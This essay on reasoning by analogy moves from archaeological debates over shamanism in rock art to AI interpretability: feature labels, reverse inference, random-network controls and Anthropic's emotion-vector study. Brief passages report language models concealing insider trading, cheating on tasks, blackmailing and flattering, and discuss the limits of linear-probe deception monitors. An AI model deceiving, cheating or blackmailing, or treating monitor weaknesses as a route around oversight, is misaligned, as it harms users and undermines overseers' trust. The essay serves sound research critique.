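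By the 1980s some archaeologists wanted to give up analogy. Wylie replied that their alternatives were mostly analogies too, and that it made more sense to separate good analogies from bad ones. A formal analogy rests on the number of likenesses and differences between two things. It is stronger when there are more likenesses, the sources are more varied, and the conclusion is more modest. A relational analogy rests on a link between the shared properties and the inferred one, ideally a causal link in which one helps to bring about the other. For example, an animal's shape is a good guide to how it swims because the two are causally linked.

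Her best example concerns gorgets, which are thin, perforated pieces of ground stone. In 1977 an archaeologist named Curren suggested that they were tools for making pottery. They closely resemble the "ribs" that modern potters use, with the same curved outline, bevelled or serrated edges and hole in the middle. Potters don't use stone ribs, but they do use ribs made of wood, metal and bone, so the material seemed not to matter much. Curren also had a causal link between shape and use, because a rib works by virtue of its shape and potters choose ribs for their shape.

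The argument was careful but wrong. Two years later Starna pointed out that gorgets often turn up at sites that are older than pottery or show no sign of it. Curren had shown that shape and function are linked among modern potters but hadn't checked whether the same link was possible where people made the gorgets.

Hill tested this kind of analogy in a study of prehistoric pueblos in the American Southwest. He thought the larger rooms were for living and cooking, as similar rooms are in modern pueblos. Those activities need light, ventilation and space, which the larger rooms had. He then looked for other remains that these activities should have left, and found them. Wylie still counts this as an analogy, but a much stronger one, because it now included similarities that would be hard to explain if Hill were wrong.

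### From the San to Ice Age Europe

In 1903, just after scholars had begun to accept the age of the European cave paintings, Salomon Reinach wrote that the only hope of learning why people made them was to ask "primitive" peoples of the present day (Lewis-Williams, 1991, *Wrestling with Analogy*).

Researchers have fairly direct testimony about San paintings in southern Africa. Lewis-Williams and Dowson describe an old woman, probably the last survivor of the southern San, who showed how dancers seeking power had turned to face the paintings in a rock shelter. Some had put their hands on painted eland, a large antelope, to draw power from them. She said shamans had put the paintings there. In the nineteenth century, a San man commented on painted figures that were part human and part animal, and Lewis-Williams took him to mean that the figures were men in trance.

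This evidence has weaknesses. The nineteenth-century speaker used metaphors, so his explanation needs interpreting too. Currie, in *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading*, points out that the modern San do not paint, and that the argument depends on cultural continuity with artists who lived up to 3,000 years earlier. He also quotes the archaeologist María Cruz Berrocal's warning that such records may preserve the view of one person or group when knowledge within a society is uneven. Still, the testimony comes from the right region and concerns the paintings themselves.

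Nobody has anything like it for Ice Age Europe. Lewis-Williams and Dowson therefore relied on the nervous system that Ice Age people presumably shared with us, which they called a neurological bridge. Their best evidence that people draw the geometric patterns they see in altered states comes from the Tukano of Colombia, who decorate houses, pots and cloth with geometric designs and identify these as things they see after taking yajé, a hallucinogenic drink.

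In a comment published with the article, Wylie explained what the bridging argument could support. It removes nearly all doubt that Ice Age people were able to see the patterns, but it does not show that they entered the states that produce them, or that they drew what they saw there. Testimony helps to answer both questions for the San, while the answers for Europe come from the resemblance between the pictures.

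John Halverson, another commentator, was more impressed by the article than most, and called its account of the geometric signs the first credible one he had seen. But he noticed that the later pages added novices on vision quests, elaborate rituals, and animal spirits that gave shamans their power. None of this follows from how the nervous system works. Lewis-Williams and Dowson had reasoned that because shamanism is so common among foraging peoples, the Ice Age probably had something like it. Halverson called this "a shameless appeal to analogy". He thought it equally possible that there was no ritual at all. Flickering light, tiredness and sensory deprivation in the dark can all bring on visions, so seeing things may have been ordinary. But then it is not obvious why people would go to such trouble to paint something ordinary.

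Lewis-Williams and Dowson replied that they had claimed only to avoid simplistic analogy, not to do without analogy altogether. They gave the example of a writer who used an Australian ritual involving a rope fringed with white feathers to explain a red line fringed with white dots in San paintings. Only their appearance connected the rope and the line. Lewis-Williams and Dowson said their own argument rested on a relation of relevance in Wylie's sense, because altered states cause people to see the patterns.

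That improves on the feathered rope, but the causal link runs from trance to patterns, and they needed to argue from patterns back to trance. The link supports that inference only if other causes seldom produce the same patterns. Robert Layton had already set out the mistake as a false syllogism: stimulating the visual system makes people see grids, and Ice Age art contains grids, so the grids come from stimulating the visual system. He wrote that the missing step is to weigh this explanation against others, such as traps, sexual signs or notation.

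The reply also does little to answer Halverson, because his complaint was about ritual, not patterns. In the article, Lewis-Williams and Dowson said that by "shaman" they meant to emphasise only altered states of consciousness, and implied nothing about social position. Halverson observed that by that definition almost anyone could have been a shaman. In their reply they accepted this, but described shamans as people who enter altered states "to perform various curing and supernatural functions". The nervous system might account for the altered states, but it doesn't account for those functions.

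In *Analogical Evidence and Shamanism in Archaeological Interpretation*, Cruz Berrocal (2011) found that shamanism was treated as a hypothesis in some arguments and as an established fact in others. She identified three kinds of analogy behind it: ethnographic, formal (based on similarities of shape) and uniformitarian (based on the assumption that the same processes operated in the past as now). The distinction is useful because support for one kind can easily be mistaken for support for the others. For example, good evidence that all brains produce zigzags supports the uniformitarian analogy, but it doesn't show that anyone in Ice Age France went on a vision quest.

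Lewis-Williams and Dowson treated the Coso engravings as "known" shamanistic art, and several commentators asked how anyone knew this. David Whitley answered in a note printed with the reply. Local people had said that "water babies" or "rock babies" made the art. Whitley argued that these beings were shamans' spirit helpers, and that naming the helper was a way of referring to the shaman. He also had evidence from an old word list that translated one local term as both "medicine man" and "a man who writes". He may well be right, but his explanation requires so much interpretation that it is awkward to treat the engravings' shamanistic origin as known rather than as a hypothesis.

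Michael Winkelman has argued that ritual, too, comes from human biology, tracing universal features of shamanism to innate capacities of the mind. If he is right, shared biology could support inferences about Ice Age ritual as well as about zigzags. But the evidence for those universals comes largely from comparing recent societies, so the argument still depends on the assumption that what these societies share goes back to the Ice Age.

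### Why biologists argue this way too

Currie thinks archaeologists worry about analogy too generally. Biologists also use living species to reconstruct extinct ones, and few consider this disreputable. His example is *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores that was about a metre tall and had a very small brain.

One theory is that the species inherited its small size from an early ancestor such as *Homo habilis*. This argument relies on a line of descent, and Currie compares it to interpreting San paintings through later San testimony. Its strength depends on how similar the traits are, how much time separates them, and how easily such traits change. The rival theory is that a larger ancestor shrank on the island, as elephants there did. This treats the species as one instance of a general pattern. Currie compares it to reading European art through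 shamanism, where nobody claims that the San and the European painters shared a culture.

The island theory had trouble explaining the small brain of *Homo floresiensis*. According to the standard model, dwarfs stop growing early, after the brain has done most of its growing, so they should have large brains for their size. The brain of *Homo floresiensis* was half the size the model predicted. Researchers then examined extinct pygmy hippos and an extinct pygmy elephant, and found that their brains had also shrunk more than the model predicted. Hippos are not much like people, but for this comparison they only had to be similar in the respects that the model covered.

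Currie concludes that ethnographic analogy can be neither accepted nor rejected in general. Each case depends on facts that researchers can often investigate. He mentions a study in which Hopi people identified objects from a thousand-year-old grave and correctly predicted what else had been found with them. This tests whether testimony can be reliable about a time so long ago, although Currie notes that the Hopi who took part might simply have been familiar with such sites. He is rather pessimistic about arguments from cultural descent, because human culture changes readily, and more hopeful about arguments from general patterns.

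His defence is convincing against anyone who wants to ban analogies. It doesn't strengthen the case for European shamanism, and Currie doesn't say it does. The hippos were useful because biologists could measure both their bodies and their brains. The equivalent for rock art would be a large sample of traditions where researchers know independently whether the artists drew their visions. Wylie suggested something like this in 1988, including a search for traditions that have the patterns without the trance. Lewis-Williams and Dowson had the San, the Coso engravings and the Tukano, all of which they chose because they thought trance was involved.

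### Names that contain the conclusion

The word "shaman" caused trouble because it implied more than its users had shown. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers constantly made the same mistake. They gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", then talked as if the programs understood things and had goals. He called such names wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for, but these names described what the programmer hoped the code would do.

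McDermott suggested calling the procedure "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding. He also recalled that the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused a lot of needless excitement. He thought a duller name describing its search method would have been better.

McDermott's programmers chose a name before they had finished the program, whereas a feature label usually has some evidence behind it from the start. But that evidence is typically about text, and a word for a mental state implies much more. The label "responds to passages about lying" describes a pattern in the inputs, while "deception" suggests that the model is deceiving someone when the feature is active. Researchers tend to use the shorter label because it is easier to remember and fits better on a graph.

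The effect is strongest when a second conclusion depends on the name. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt prompted language models to attend to their own processing, and the models often claimed to have experiences. In one model, suppressing features associated with deception and role-play made such claims more frequent, while strengthening the features made them rarer. If the features really concern deception, this suggests that the model is being less honest when it denies having experiences. If they concern something that merely accompanies deception in text, such as a guarded tone, the result is little evidence about honesty. Suppressing the features also improved the model's answers on a test of truthfulness, which gives the label some support, but the conclusion about honesty still depends on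 the label being right. The researchers did not present the results as direct evidence of consciousness.

### Reading a mental state from activity

Brain researchers call Layton's false syllogism "reverse inference" when it appears in their own work. For example, researchers find in an experiment that fear activates a certain brain region. Later, someone sees the region active during another task and concludes that the person was afraid. The conclusion doesn't follow, because many other mental processes might activate the same region.

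Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference. Let $M$ be the mental process and $A$ the activity:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

The experiment measures $P(A \mid M)$, how often the process produces the activity. Inferring the process from the activity also requires $P(A \mid \text{not } M)$, how often the activity occurs without the process, and $P(M)$, how likely the process was before the activity was observed.

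Russell Poldrack worked out an example in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He used a database of brain imaging experiments to ask whether activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, shows that someone is using language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). If language was as likely as not beforehand, activity raises its probability from 50% to 69%:

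$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

That is weak evidence, even though the association is one of the best known in brain science. The answer also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Only 166 of the 365 comparisons in which the area was active, or 45%, involved language.

The same calculation applies to features, and some researchers have measured its inputs. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, using a linear probe, which is a direction fitted to labelled examples. Their examples came from a model told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe on more realistic cases, such as a model that concealed insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught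 between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses.

Even with these figures, most of the responses the probe flags could be honest if deception is rare. If a model deceives its users in one response out of a thousand, 100,000 responses will include 100 deceptive ones. At the lower figure of 95%, the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged responses, or about 9%, are then deceptive. If one response in ten were deceptive, the figure would be 91%.

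The choice of comparison matters even more. The 1% came from chats unrelated to deception. A model that helps someone write a spy novel or warns a pensioner about a scam is handling the idea of deception without deceiving anyone. If the probe flagged 60% of honest responses of this kind (an invented figure), a flag would multiply the odds of deception by only about 1.6, compared with 95 for ordinary chat. Readers could not detect this problem from the headline result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that the probes did not yet work well enough to serve as a robust defence.

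A high detection rate shows that the probe's direction distinguishes the responses that researchers classed as deceptive. It does not separately show that the model had a belief, or an intention about somebody else's belief. The word "deceptive" implies both, because a person who deceives someone normally says something they believe to be false and intends the other person to believe it.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

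*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a thorough Anthropic study of features named after mental states. It found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, including "happy" and "desperate".

The researchers started with the names, which were words for emotions. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories, starting from the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to become clear. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction, or emotion vector, for each word.

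A vector made this way might track nothing more than emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The matching vectors generally responded most. In a neater test, they took a sentence about swallowing a certain number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain and changed only the number. As the dose moved from safe to dangerous, the activity of the emotion vectors changed too. The words were almost identical, so the vectors must reflect something about what the sentence means. (They might still reflect danger in general and not fear, which this test could not distinguish.)

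They also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting spreadsheets 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (-0.74). When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the model's activations at the words describing an activity, its score rose by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about

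$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-212/400}} \approx 77\%$$

of their comparisons. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce the same activity to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preferences also shifted them most.

This is good evidence that the vectors influence choices, but weaker evidence that they change anything like mood. The researchers steered the model while it processed the description of the activity, so they may have made the activity seem more pleasant, as a warmer description would. The experiment also provides more evidence about whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant than about which emotion it is.

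A human emotion has many properties, and the evidence covers some of them much better than others:

| Property of a human emotion | Evidence for the emotion vectors |
|---|---|
| Certain situations provoke it | The vectors respond to matching situations, even when the prompt doesn't name the emotion |
| It varies with what is at stake | Changing a single number in a prompt changes the response |
| It affects choices | Steering changes which activities the model prefers |
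| It can lead to bad behaviour | The vectors influence how often the model cheats on tasks, blackmails or flatters |
| It persists for a time | Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state held in persistent activity |
| It belongs to the one who has it | The same vectors respond to the emotions of other people and of fictional characters |
| It involves the body | The model has no body |
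| It feels like something | The experiments do not test this |

The rows on persistence and ownership are the most informative. A frightened person usually stays frightened for a while, but the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. The model can still track how a character has been feeling by attending to earlier points. The vectors also activate when somebody else is upset. They resemble a reader's understanding of grief more than grief itself, which is presumably why the title refers to emotion concepts.

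Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and that depends on these internal representations. They stress that the term does not imply subjective experience. They add that the same method could produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, though few people would conclude from a hunger vector that the model was hungry.

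The qualification may be lost when others describe the work. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, reports that the model began to cheat on a test when researchers increased the activity associated with desperation. It concludes that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. Calling this psychiatric implies that the model is a patient, which the experiments don't show, although the term might be a harmless figure of speech. The commentary also says it is debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

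The analogy is better than a list of likenesses because it has a causal argument behind it. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents frustration will predict better. Further training teaches the model to play a human-like character. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that it may be natural for such a model to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

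This link is plausible, but it has the same limits as the neurological bridge. It explains why a model would represent emotions and use them to predict what a character says next. It gives no reason to expect the model to feel them, because a model could predict a sad person's words equally well without feeling sad. For the same reason, emotional language is poor evidence of emotion in a language model. People who write "I'm desperate" usually are, but a system trained on human writing would produce the sentence whether or not it felt desperate. In terms of Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid M)$ and $P(A \mid \text{not } M)$ are both high, so observing $A$ hardly changes the probability of $M$.

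### Edge detectors, where the comparison worked

Analogies between networks and brains are sometimes accurate. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop first-layer units that respond in much the same way, although nobody designs them to. Researchers call these units edge detectors, and few dispute the name.

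The name is safe partly because it claims so little. A simple version of such a unit looks at three neighbouring pixels and has weights of -1, 0 and 1. If their brightness values are 5, 5 and 5, its output is

$$(-1 \times 5) + (0 \times 5) + (1 \times 5) = 0$$

If the three brightness values are 1, 5 and 9, the output is 8. A uniformly bright patch of 9, 9 and 9 gives 0. The unit responds to a change in brightness from left to right, not to the overall level. Anyone can work this out from the weights, without collecting examples or guessing what they have in common. Units deeper in a network are much harder to read this way because their inputs are the results of many earlier computations.

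Researchers can also explain why brains and networks arrive at the same solution. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program, an early relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct patches of natural photographs by adding together a few elements from a learned set. Most of the elements came to resemble small edges at various angles, like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. Natural photographs are full of edges, so edges tend to be useful to a system that has to describe them with only a few elements. Currie hopes to find this kind of general pattern in human culture, where similar problems lead to similar solutions. Far more independent cases support the pattern in networks than support the one in European shamanism, since researchers have trained a great many image networks.

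The analogy failed when people extended it from detecting edges to recognising objects. People recognise objects largely by their outlines, and many researchers assumed that networks with edge detectors did the same by combining edges into outlines. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that gave the shape of one object the surface texture of another. People identified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while standard image networks usually classified it as an elephant. The networks did detect edges, but they used them to identify textures much more than researchers had expected.

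## Comparison with cases where the meaning cannot be present

John Clegg liked the entoptic model and thought he might use it himself, but in his comment on Lewis-Williams and Dowson's article he complained that it had no control. A control is a comparison case in which researchers know the claimed meaning is absent. Grids and zigzags are evidence of trance only if people who have never been in a trance draw them less often, and nobody had checked. Clegg suggested asking artists to draw in a laboratory before they entered an altered state. He expected ordinary pictures to contain many of the same forms, because ordinary people have the same visual system.

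He had in mind the precedent of psychologists who once believed that certain traits in patients' drawings were signs of mental illness. Anne Anastasi found the same traits in drawings by sane adults with no training in art. In 1940 she and her co-author Foley explained how such a mistake arises. Children, psychiatric patients and most other adults have had no drawing lessons, so a psychologist who studies only patients may attribute the effects of lacking lessons to illness, and one who studies only children may attribute them to age. Separating these causes requires comparing many groups that differ in different respects.

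Clegg also gave an example, perhaps unintentionally, of how easily a researcher can accept a model when there is no control. He had been studying engravings in western New South Wales, some of which resembled nothing in particular, and had interpreted them as an artist's exploratory variations. After reading the article, he realised that they might instead have come from the nervous system in an altered state, and the engravings fitted both explanations.

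### Looking for a control in rock art

Some of the laboratory research behind the entoptic model included a control. *The Role of Trance in the Creation of Rock Art Images* (Bullen 2010) describes experiments in which the psychologist Ronald Siegel compared hallucinogens with a placebo, amphetamine and a sedative. People who took the placebo reported black and white random forms that drifted aimlessly, while those who took hallucinogens reported mainly lattices and tunnels, with red colours and exploding, rotating movement. Siegel had trained some participants to use a fixed code of eight forms by showing them hundreds of slides, which may have influenced what they noticed. Still, the results are decent evidence that the drugs change what people see. They are less useful for interpreting drawings, because someone who has seen nothing unusual can still draw a lattice.

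Horowitz came closer to collecting the drawings that Clegg wanted. He asked psychiatric patients to draw their hallucinations, and 80 colleagues to draw what they saw when falling asleep, pressing on their eyeballs or looking at a bright sky. But he pooled the results and published only the shapes that recurred, so nobody can compare one group with another.

In a small study of her own, first reported in 1993, Bullen gave 17 students a very brief hypnotic induction and asked them to draw what they saw. Eight drew circles of some kind. Bullen argues that the circle comes naturally to people, and she objects to treating the circles in rock art as copies of visions. With only 17 students, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. She gives no figure for students who drew without hypnosis, so her study lacks the same control. A defender of the trance theory could also claim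 the result as support, since hypnosis is arguably a mild altered state. Her remark about scoring is more useful. She writes that she could have broken every drawing down into circles, spirals and wavy lines, but that this would have falsified the data.

Bullen also describes a good control case, the work of Gulumbu Yunupingu, a Yolngu artist from northern Australia who covered huge bark paintings with tiny stars. People in altered states sometimes see stars, so a researcher with no informant might have concluded that she painted visions she had in trance. She explained that the stars were those of the night sky, and that the small dots represented the peoples of the world.

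A more systematic approach is to look for motifs that are much more common in art based on visions than in other art. Dronfield (1995), in *Subjective vision and the source of Irish megalithic art*, analysed "diagnostic forms" in the engravings of Irish passage tombs, which include spirals, lozenges and turning curves. As an invented example, suppose grids appear in 60% of the traditions whose artists draw visions and in 50% of the others. Finding a grid then multiplies the odds that the art is based on visions by only 1.2. If a certain kind of spiral appears in 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, finding one multiplies the odds by 10, even though most vision-based art lacks it.

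Lewis-Williams and Dowson chose their six forms because people in altered states often report them. Those reports help estimate only the first of the two percentages. Estimating the second requires a good sample of traditions whose artists are known not to have drawn visions, which is hard to assemble.

Archaeologists could also test themselves on rock that nobody has marked. Pareidolia is the tendency to see meaningful things in random patterns, such as a face in a cloud. Hodgson (2023) argues in *Seeing Beyond Pareidolia* that it can mislead researchers into accepting natural marks as rock art. A researcher who found as many animals on untouched rock as on a decorated wall would have good reason to doubt the animals on the wall. This control is imperfect because Ice Age painters sometimes built a picture around a natural shape. At Tito Bustillo in Spain, someone turned the contours of the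 rock into a bison and used a large dot for its eye.

### A dead salmon and a random network

Interpretability researchers can make their own control case by using a network with random weights. Weights are the numbers that determine a network's computations, and they start out random before training adjusts them. A network with random weights has learned nothing about legal language or deception, so if a method finds features for these things in it, the method can't be detecting something the network learned.

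The best-known version of this test comes from brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, which was common practice at the time.

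*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration on BERT, a Google language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 film reviews through it, and averaged its activations over each review. They found the main directions in which the averages varied at each layer and checked whether any correlated with a review being positive or negative. Several passed the usual test of statistical significance. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did somewhat better than chance at predicting the sentiment of reviews not used in its training.

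These two results have different causes. The correlations resemble the salmon's brain signals, and since each was weak, the researchers expected them to disappear after correcting for the number of tests. The classifier's success was probably genuine. The reviews already contained information about sentiment, and although a random network scrambles its input, it scrambles a word such as "dreadful" fairly consistently, so a classifier can learn to recognise the result.

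Removing an effect of this kind requires a comparison with a random network, because the effect is real and statistical correction cannot remove it. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of reviews right using a trained network's activations and 65% using a random network's (both figures are invented). Only the 15-point difference is evidence that training added anything, though most people would compare the 80% with the 50% expected from guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test and reports that, for classifiers, it eliminates some false discoveries and makes the apparent effects much smaller.

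Researchers had met the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that such maps could still look plausible. A method that outlines whatever is in the picture would trace a bird even for a network that cannot recognise birds, and the resulting map would still look like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird".

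### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to sparse autoencoders. (A transformer is the kind of network that most language models use.) They worked with the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

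- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (an embedding is the list of numbers with which a model first represents a token);
- the trained model with a fresh random embedding every time a token appeared.

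They expected labels to fail on the last version, because a word that is represented differently each time leaves nothing consistent to find. They trained new autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to write the labels and then to take the fuzzing test.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with fresh embeddings scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. The results changed little when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the number of active features.

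Some labels from the random models are good examples of overinterpretation. In a model whose weights and embeddings were both random, one feature responded to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. In an untrained model, another feature responded to "trainers". Its label began with nouns for people who train others, although the printed passages also mentioned training equipment and a range of Asics shoes.

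A little algebra explains why features survive in a random network. Suppose the input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero, so that $x \approx Dz$. Multiplying by a random table of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx \approx (WD)z$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the strengths the same, so an autoencoder can learn the new directions and recover much the same features. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may add to it, but they left open which effect matters more in language models.

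Most of the replies accepted these results but disputed their importance. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ...*, one commenter pointed out that features for a single token are the easiest to label, because "activates on this token" is easy to guess and check. Nearly all the features printed for the random models were single-token features. The same commenter had found a feature in a trained model that responded to a token's position in the text, and did not expect a random model to have one.

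The discussion also cited a control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of code or mathematical typesetting. They found no sensible interpretations for the second kind. Automated scores also separated the trained model from the random one in that study, so the overlap Heap and colleagues found does not always occur. Other researchers working with chess transcripts found that autoencoders extracted much better structure from trained models than from random ones.

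Heap and colleagues' own measurements support much of the reply. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has $H = 0$, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has $H = 3$. In the trained models, $H$ rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models, it tended to stay lower and did not rise in this way. Some features in the trained models also responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well, whereas such features in the random models tended to match theirs poorly.

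The average score over 100 features had hidden this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not establish that autoencoders have found something the model learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their conclusion seems right and is compatible with nearly everything the commenters said.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines how strongly each feature responds to an input, and its decoder contains the dictionary of directions. Besides their tests with planted directions, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of autoencoder on real activations. The first had a fixed dictionary of random directions. The second had a fixed random encoder, so only the dictionary and the activation thresholds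 could adapt. In the third, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. The reconstruction test measures how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder accounts for. The probing test uses the single most useful feature to predict a property of a text, such as its language or topic. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. In the editing test, researchers transfer feature values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

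Here are the average scores over three runs for one kind of autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the version with restricted directions also scored well, averaging about 0.88 on a test where guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Some features in the handicapped autoencoders had labels about kindness, measurements, and future events and deadlines. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

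Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, which is a little too strong. They compare the trained autoencoders with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did best on all of them. Training also made a statistically significant difference in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

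The version that did best overall is the least random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each entry in the dictionary could therefore turn a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any entry could reach a given true direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but a direction may not need to be exact to be useful.

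The editing score needs its own control. It averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the score barely separates good autoencoders from useless ones. One autoencoder with random directions reconstructed nothing, and its features predicted no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained versions scored about 0.53.

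On the Gemma layer in the table, random directions kept nearly nine tenths of the trained autoencoder's advantage over 0.5 in probing, but only about a quarter in editing. So probing with a single feature looks like poor evidence that a dictionary is good. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. The editing result is more encouraging for trained dictionaries than the paper's summary suggests, at least on that layer.

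Noise in the scores is also a problem when the gaps are this small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. It does this partly by rerunning them on the same autoencoder with different random choices and checking whether they can distinguish autoencoders at different stages of training. Two of the scores failed more than one kind of check, and the paper recommends dropping them. Most of the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

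### What each kind of randomisation tests

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the language model and randomising the autoencoder challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. A good score on a control therefore means different things depending on what the researchers randomised:

| What is random | What stays intact | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The text and the model's architecture | The score may reflect patterns in the text and not anything the model learned |
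| All the weights except the embeddings | The text and the learned embeddings | The score may reflect what the model learned about single tokens, not its later computation |
| A fresh embedding for every token | The trained weights of the later layers | Something is wrong with the labelling or scoring |
| The dictionary's directions | The trained model and a learned encoder | The score doesn't depend much on finding the right directions |
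| The encoder | The trained model and a learned dictionary | The score doesn't depend much on learning when each feature should respond |

A researcher could also randomise only one block of layers to find out whether a result depends on that block, or use a partly trained model to find out when a feature appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses how easy such comparisons are to make. Brain researchers lack this option because they cannot randomise a volunteer's brain.

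A control is only informative if it otherwise resembles the real case, so Heap and colleagues matched the spread of their random weights to that of the trained ones. On their measurements, these randomized models resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. If they had used only the untrained model, some of the difference might have come from the size of the weights rather than from what the network had learned. Similarly, comparing Ice Age signs with engineering drawings would reveal many differences, but few related to trance.

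### Too many tests

The salmon appeared to react because researchers tested many places at once, and the same mistake is easy to make with dictionaries of features. If a researcher tests 100,000 features that have nothing to do with deception, about 5,000 will still appear related to it at the usual 5% significance level.

The problem remains when some features are relevant. If 1,000 of the 100,000 are relevant and the test detects 80% of those, the researcher finds 800 real connections. The other 99,000 features produce about 4,950 false connections, so 86% of the connections found are false. A language model could write plausible labels for many of the false ones.

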